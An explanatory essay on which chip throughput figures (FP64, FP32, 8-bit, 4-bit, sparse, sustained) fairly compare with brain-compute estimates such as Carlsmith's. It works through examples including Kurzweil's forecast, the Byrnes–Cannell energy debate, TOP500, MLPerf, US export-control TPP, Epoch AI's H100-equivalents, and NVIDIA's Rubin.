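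Kondo reports an FP64 gain of at least 5.7 times over Fugaku's 537 petaFLOP/s, but 2.6 exaFLOP/s plus a small contribution from the CPUs is only 4.9 times Fugaku's figure. The 5.7 fits a target of 3.0 exaFLOP/s, which Matsuoka (2025) gave two months later in *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum*.

The choice of format matters less here for a comparison with the brain, because FugakuNEXT's FP64 target is already 26 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Only the larger figures come near 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain would take more than that.

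### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil forecast that about $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. This was his estimate of the rate needed to simulate the brain's functions. The word "calculations" does not specify a number format.

Epoch AI lists the RTX 3080, a gaming GPU that NVIDIA sold for $699 in 2020, at 3×10^13 FLOP/s in FP32, which was too slow for the forecast by a factor of more than 300. The RTX 5080, which NVIDIA launched in January 2025 at $999, is closer to the forecast's price. Its 10,752 FP32 cores run at 2.62 GHz, giving an FP32 peak of 5.6×10^13 FLOP/s. NVIDIA advertises it at 1,801 "AI TOPS", which is its FP4 rate with sparsity.

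| RTX 5080 | Peak (FLOP/s) | Against Kurzweil's 10^16 | Projected year for 10^16 | Against Carlsmith's 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 5.6×10^13 | 178 times too slow | 2043 | 18 times too slow |
| FP4, dense | 9.0×10^14 | 11 times too slow | 2033 | 1.1 times too slow |
| FP4, sparse | 1.8×10^15 | 5.6 times too slow | 2031 | 1.8 times fast enough |

The projected years assume that FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the rate Epoch AI found for general GPUs in FP32. FP4 may not follow that rate, so the gap of about twelve years between the first and last rows is more certain than the years themselves. Adjusting for inflation makes the forecast look slightly better, because $999 in 2025 was worth about $600 in 2005 money. But the $999 covers only the graphics card, not the rest of the computer.

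Kurzweil's forecast failed under all three conventions by his own threshold. If we use Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s instead, the RTX 5080 meets the target about five years late if we count the multiplications by zero that the hardware skips, and narrowly misses it if we don't.

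## Which figure is the fair one to set beside a brain estimate?

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated that simulating a brain would take 200 kilowatts of electricity, costing about $20 an hour. He divided Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by about 5×10^9 FLOP per joule, which he took from a list of supercomputers. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain's energy efficiency, objected in a comment that one A100 has a peak of more than 10^15 operations per second and draws only 250 watts. That comes to 5×10^12 operations per joule, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

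Cannell also thought that 10^14 operations per second would be enough. Using both of his numbers, the computer would need 20 watts, the same as a human brain.

### Where the factor of a thousand comes from

Supercomputer lists normally give FP64 speeds measured on whole machines. Cannell's figure matches the A100's INT8 peak with sparsity, 1.25×10^15 OP/s, divided by the rated power of the chip alone. The table goes from his figure to Byrnes's step by step.

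| Change | Operations per joule | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell's figure: A100, INT8, sparse peak | 5.0×10^12 | – |
| Leave out the skipped zeros | 2.5×10^12 | 2 |
| INT8 to FP16 | 1.25×10^12 | 2 |
| FP16 to FP64, both on matrix units | 7.8×10^10 | 16 |
| FP64 on matrix units to FP64 on vector units | 3.9×10^10 | 2 |
| Peak to measured, if Linpack reaches about 77% of peak | 3.0×10^10 | 1.3 |
| Whole machine's power, and older machines: Byrnes's figure | 5×10^9 | 6 |

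Number formats account for a factor of 32, much more than anything else in the table. The last factor is a remainder that is hard to split. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the power draw of an AI data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would leave a factor of about 3 for older hardware. Going from FP16 to FP64 by way of TF32 and FP32 would also change the breakdown, attributing a factor of up to 8 to the matrix units instead of 2.

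Byrnes guessed that most of the gap came from comparing matrix operations with operations on arbitrary numbers fetched from memory. The memory part of this guess is probably wrong, because Linpack also spends most of its time multiplying matrices. He agreed that the GPU figure was closer to what we should expect, and added a note to his post.

If 8 bits are enough, Cannell's figure should still be halved for the skipped zeros and halved again for the rest of the data centre. That gives 1.25×10^12 operations per joule, 250 times Byrnes's figure. So they disagreed mainly about precision, although neither said so. Hardware has also become more efficient by Byrnes's convention. TOP500 lists JEDI, the German machine that led the June 2025 Green500 ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, at 7.3×10^10 FLOP per joule in FP64. At that rate, Byrnes's simulation would use 14 kilowatts.

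Byrnes later switched conventions. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI and compares it with 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s for an RTX 4090, which is the card's FP32 vector peak. A commenter accepted 10^14 spikes per second but replied that these are "highly sparse ops", which GPUs handle differently from brains. At the rate GeNN achieved on an RTX 4090, delivering 10^14 spikes per second through synapses would take about 28,000 cards.

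### Four tests

A chip figure is comparable with a brain estimate if it passes four tests:

1. The number format is precise enough for the operation that the estimate counts.
2. The hardware carries out every operation in the count.
3. The same convention applies at every date in the comparison.
4. The figure covers the same unit of hardware as the claim, whether that is a chip, a rack or a whole machine with its cooling.

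An FP64 figure always passes these tests on precision, because they allow more precision than necessary. But it may understate what the hardware can do, so the best measure of capacity is the highest passing figure that the program could use.

| Figure | Precise enough? | All carried out? | Same convention since | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 Linpack result | yes | yes | 1993 | whole machine |
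| FP32 vector peak | almost always | yes, at full use | before matrix units | chip |
| Dense 16-bit matrix peak | for neural networks | yes, at full use | 2017 | chip |
| Dense 8-bit matrix peak | probably, for synapses and trained networks | yes, at full use | 2018 (INT8), 2022 (FP8) | chip |
| Dense 4-bit matrix peak | for running many trained networks | yes, at full use | 2024 | chip |
| Sparse peak | depends on the format | no | 2020 | chip |
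| Sustained rate on a named program | depends on the program | yes | only if someone reruns the program | whatever ran it |

The fair figure depends on the claim. The dense 8-bit matrix peak, reduced to the share that programs sustain, is the best starting point for judging whether current chips could run an artificial network as capable as a brain. The dense 16-bit peak is better for comparisons across dates because it is available for older chips. A claim about simulating spiking neurons requires the measured speed of a simulator.

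### The case for each figure

An FP64 Linpack result is most useful as a lower bound on a machine's throughput. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026, reached 2.198×10^18 FLOP/s, about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak, according to *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026). That is 22 times the top of Carlsmith's main range, and the comparison can't be faulted for using low-precision arithmetic.

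The comparison depends heavily on whether the unit is one processor or the whole machine. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine with 13,789,440 cores in 304-core processors, so it has 45,360 processors. Each contributed 4.8×10^13 FLOP/s, about a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate. The whole machine draws about 42.2 megawatts, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026), enough to power two million human brains.

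The FP32 vector peak suits programs that simulate individual neurons by stepping through their equations, but it understates what a chip can do with an artificial neural network. On Rubin, the dense BF16 matrix peak is 31 times higher.

Dense 16-bit matrix arithmetic is good enough for both training and running neural networks, and NVIDIA has offered it since the V100. This makes it the best choice for a trend line. But it probably undervalues new chips, whose makers have put most of the added silicon into narrower formats.

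The 8-bit peak best matches what Carlsmith wrote, since he guessed that 8 bits would be adequate for a signal crossing a synapse. It also agrees with neuroscientists' measurements of synapse sizes. Anyone making the comparison should state whether the figure is for FP8 or INT8, because the two peaks differ by a factor of 70 on Rubin. The case for the 4-bit peak is narrower because it applies only to trained networks that keep their accuracy in 4 bits, and the convention is too new for comparing dates.

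A sparse peak is not a fair figure to compare with a brain estimate because it counts operations that the chip skips. Even for a network that already has the 2:4 pattern, it is better to multiply the dense rate by the pruned network's measured speedup.

In principle, sustained throughput is the fairest figure to compare with a brain estimate. Carlsmith's spike count uses the average rate at which neurons fire, not the highest rate they could reach. If every synapse received 100 spikes per second, the count would be 10^16 to 10^17 instead of 10^13 to 10^15. A chip's peak throughput corresponds to that higher count.

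In another online discussion of brain efficiency, one participant defended peak figures with the example of a student's first GPU program. The program may waste most of the chip's operations, but we still rate the chip by its peak because the software is at fault. This is a good reason to print the peak next to the sustained rate. The sustained rate is still needed because a claim that a chip can do the brain's work is about the chip and its software together.

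### TOP500 and its mixed-precision counterpart

Several institutions have already had to choose a convention, each for its own purpose. The TOP500's organisers wanted to rank machines for scientific simulation, so they fixed the program (Linpack) and the precision (FP64). A second benchmark, first called HPL-AI and now HPL-MxP, followed when low-precision hardware became common. Buck explains that no benchmark at the time measured the mixed-precision speed of the largest machines as Linpack measured their FP64 speed. In a third benchmark, HPCG, processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

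HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* gives all three results for El Capitan, an American supercomputer:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | El Capitan (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP | matrix arithmetic, mostly in low precision | 1.67×10^19 |
| Linpack (HPL) | matrix arithmetic in FP64 | 1.74×10^18 |
| HPCG | memory-intensive arithmetic | 1.74×10^16 |

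The highest of these three measured speeds of one machine is 960 times the lowest, so "sustained throughput" means little unless the program is named. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives LineShine's HPCG result as 22.00 petaFLOP/s, which is only 1 per cent of its Linpack result. For Fugaku, the share is just under 4 per cent.

Of the three, HPCG is the closest to a simulation of spiking neurons, because it stores only the non-zero entries of a very sparse matrix and does little arithmetic with each. It is still easier for hardware to run than such a simulation, because its non-zero entries follow a regular pattern, unlike synapses. HPL-MxP is closer to the work of artificial neural networks, but different machines may use different low-precision formats to get their scores. Using HPL-MxP can also change which machines count as exascale. In TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's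 First Exascale System* (2025), SoftBank's CHIE-4 reaches 3.3 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP but is not among the four machines that had passed 1 exaFLOP/s on Linpack.

Fixing the program, the precision and the unit also works well for brain comparisons, but the programs themselves are unsuitable because a brain model doesn't solve linear equations.

### MLPerf and the accuracy requirement

To let buyers compare AI hardware, MLPerf's organisers time a standard model on a standard task rather than counting operations. This doesn't settle which shortcuts competitors may take. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which introduced the test for running trained models, warns that storing weights in fewer bits or removing some of them can drastically reduce a model's quality.

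The benchmark treats the two shortcuts, reduced precision and sparsity, differently. Under MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines*, competitors in the "closed" division may reduce the precision of the weights but may not alter them in any other way, and the model must keep 99 or 99.9 per cent of the reference accuracy, depending on the task. Competitors who break either rule can still enter the "open" division. Dave Salvator of NVIDIA explained in HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022) that in the closed division "everybody has to do the same math", and that there was no provision yet for sparsity.

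This is harder to apply to Rubin because the chip can create zeros while a model runs without changing any weights. The rule on weights therefore doesn't obviously exclude it, although Salvator's principle does. The division a result appears in isn't a reliable sign of its precision either. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* describes 4-bit results that the company entered in the open division while maintaining that they met all the closed division's requirements.

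MLPerf's rule on precision is the best one to follow in a brain comparison. It accepts any number format in which a model reaches a target score based on a reference model, so we don't have to decide how many bits are enough in general. We can't apply the rule directly to the brain, because nobody has a working brain model to serve as the reference. The nearest substitute is an artificial network that matches people on a particular task. We can count its FLOP/s in the narrowest format that keeps its score.

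### Export controls and operations times bits

The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, mainly to slow China's military use of AI, and the regulator needed a number that works for chips with different formats. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines "total processing performance" (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication. If a chip has different values in different formats, the highest one counts. For chips that handle both dense and sparse matrices, only the dense rate counts. One threshold for control is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 teraOP/s at 8 bits or 300 teraFLOP/s at 16.

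An A100 is just above the threshold, at 312 × 16 = 4,992. An H100 comes to about 15,800 in either BF16 (989 × 16) or FP8 (1,979 × 8), so the choice of format makes no difference. The choice matters on Rubin, which comes to 64,000 in BF16 and 140,000 in FP8.

Comparing Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s with an H100 in TPP still requires choosing a format for the brain, because TPP depends on bit length. At 8 bits the brain estimate is 8,000, about half the H100's value, and at 16 bits it is 16,000, slightly more than the H100's. Counting only the highest value makes sense for a regulator who doesn't want to miss a powerful chip, but in a brain comparison it would favour whichever format makes the chip look best. The dense-only rule still applies in a brain comparison.

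The regulator's choice of measure has also depended on what it was trying to control. The Federal Register notice *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older formula that included operations on short words. The agencies complained that the older formula equated cheap, widely available processors with specialised vector supercomputers. The new one counts operations of 64 bits or more, and US rules still used it for general computers when they adopted TPP for AI chips.

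Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed case-by-case review of chip sales to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory must check the specifications before shipment. Brain comparisons would also benefit from including memory bandwidth alongside peak throughput.

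### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI measures the computing power of the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second, in FP8 or INT8, by the H100's, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that this width is now common for both training and running models. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications.

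This convention meets the tests better than the others. It uses dense throughput, specifies the precision, and applies to single chips. One H100-equivalent is about 2×10^15 operations per second, which is about twice Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain if 8-bit precision is enough.

Epoch AI adds that the choice of bit width usually doesn't matter, but Rubin is an exception, counting as 8.8 H100s in FP8 and only 4 in BF16. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares chips by a different measure, TPP.

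The newest measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is the Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit peak throughput grew 2.6-fold. The index is for language-model workloads, so its values don't transfer to brain models. But the gap between the growth rates is another sign that peak throughput alone can mislead, in this case by understating progress.

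### A full statement for Rubin

A complete comparison for one 2026 chip looks like this:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Hardware | one Rubin GPU package, on NVIDIA's preliminary figures |
| Format and circuit | FP8 on matrix units |
| Sparsity | dense |
| Peak | 1.75×10^16 FLOP/s |
| Sustained | about 8.8×10^15 FLOP/s in large matrix multiplications |
| Brain estimate | Carlsmith: 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, central estimate 10^15 |
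| Counting rule | 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, none while the synapse is silent |
| Sustained rate ÷ brain estimate | 0.09 to 880, and 8.8 at the central estimate |

The sustained value is based on the assumption that Rubin will reach at least half of its dense peak on large FP8 multiplications, as NVIDIA's previous generation did. The comparison also treats Carlsmith's number as a budget for an artificial network, though he didn't derive it from such a network.

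One Rubin GPU can probably sustain about 9×10^15 dense FP8 FLOP/s. That is about nine times Carlsmith's central estimate, a tenth of the top of his range and 900 times the bottom. Other conventions give very different ratios to the central estimate.

| Convention for one Rubin GPU | Ratio to 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| FP4, sparse peak (NVIDIA's headline figure) | 50 |
| FP8, dense peak | 17.5 |
| FP8, dense, half of peak | 8.8 |
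| The same, if each of Carlsmith's FLOPs is a full multiply-accumulate | 4.4 |
| BF16, dense, half of peak | 2 |
| FP32, vector peak | 0.13 |
| FP8, using each weight once per fetch from memory | 0.04 |

The last row concerns a single copy of a network that processes one input at a time, as a brain does. Rubin can read 1.92×10^13 one-byte weights per second and do 2 FLOP with each, or 3.8×10^13 FLOP/s. To sustain half of its peak, it would have to run about 230 copies of the network together and use each weight it reads for all of them. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to keep up with a person, the 230 copies would together do the work of nearly nine brains, but each would run 26 times slower than real time. Anyone who calls hardware brain-equivalent should therefore say whether they mean total work or one copy in real time.

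For a spiking simulation, the comparison has to count spikes through synapses for both the GPU and the brain. At 7 bytes per synapse, Rubin's memory bandwidth allows at most 2.7×10^12 spikes through synapses per second. Matching Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 per second for the brain would take between 4 and 365 GPUs at that limit, and probably many more in practice.

The statement also updates the answer to the question Byrnes and Cannell were discussing. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubins at a site with a 100-megawatt supply, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use. At half of the dense FP8 peak, that is 3.5×10^12 FLOP per joule, so 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 290 watts. If the work needed FP64 on vector units, at three quarters of peak, the same rate would take about 100 kilowatts.
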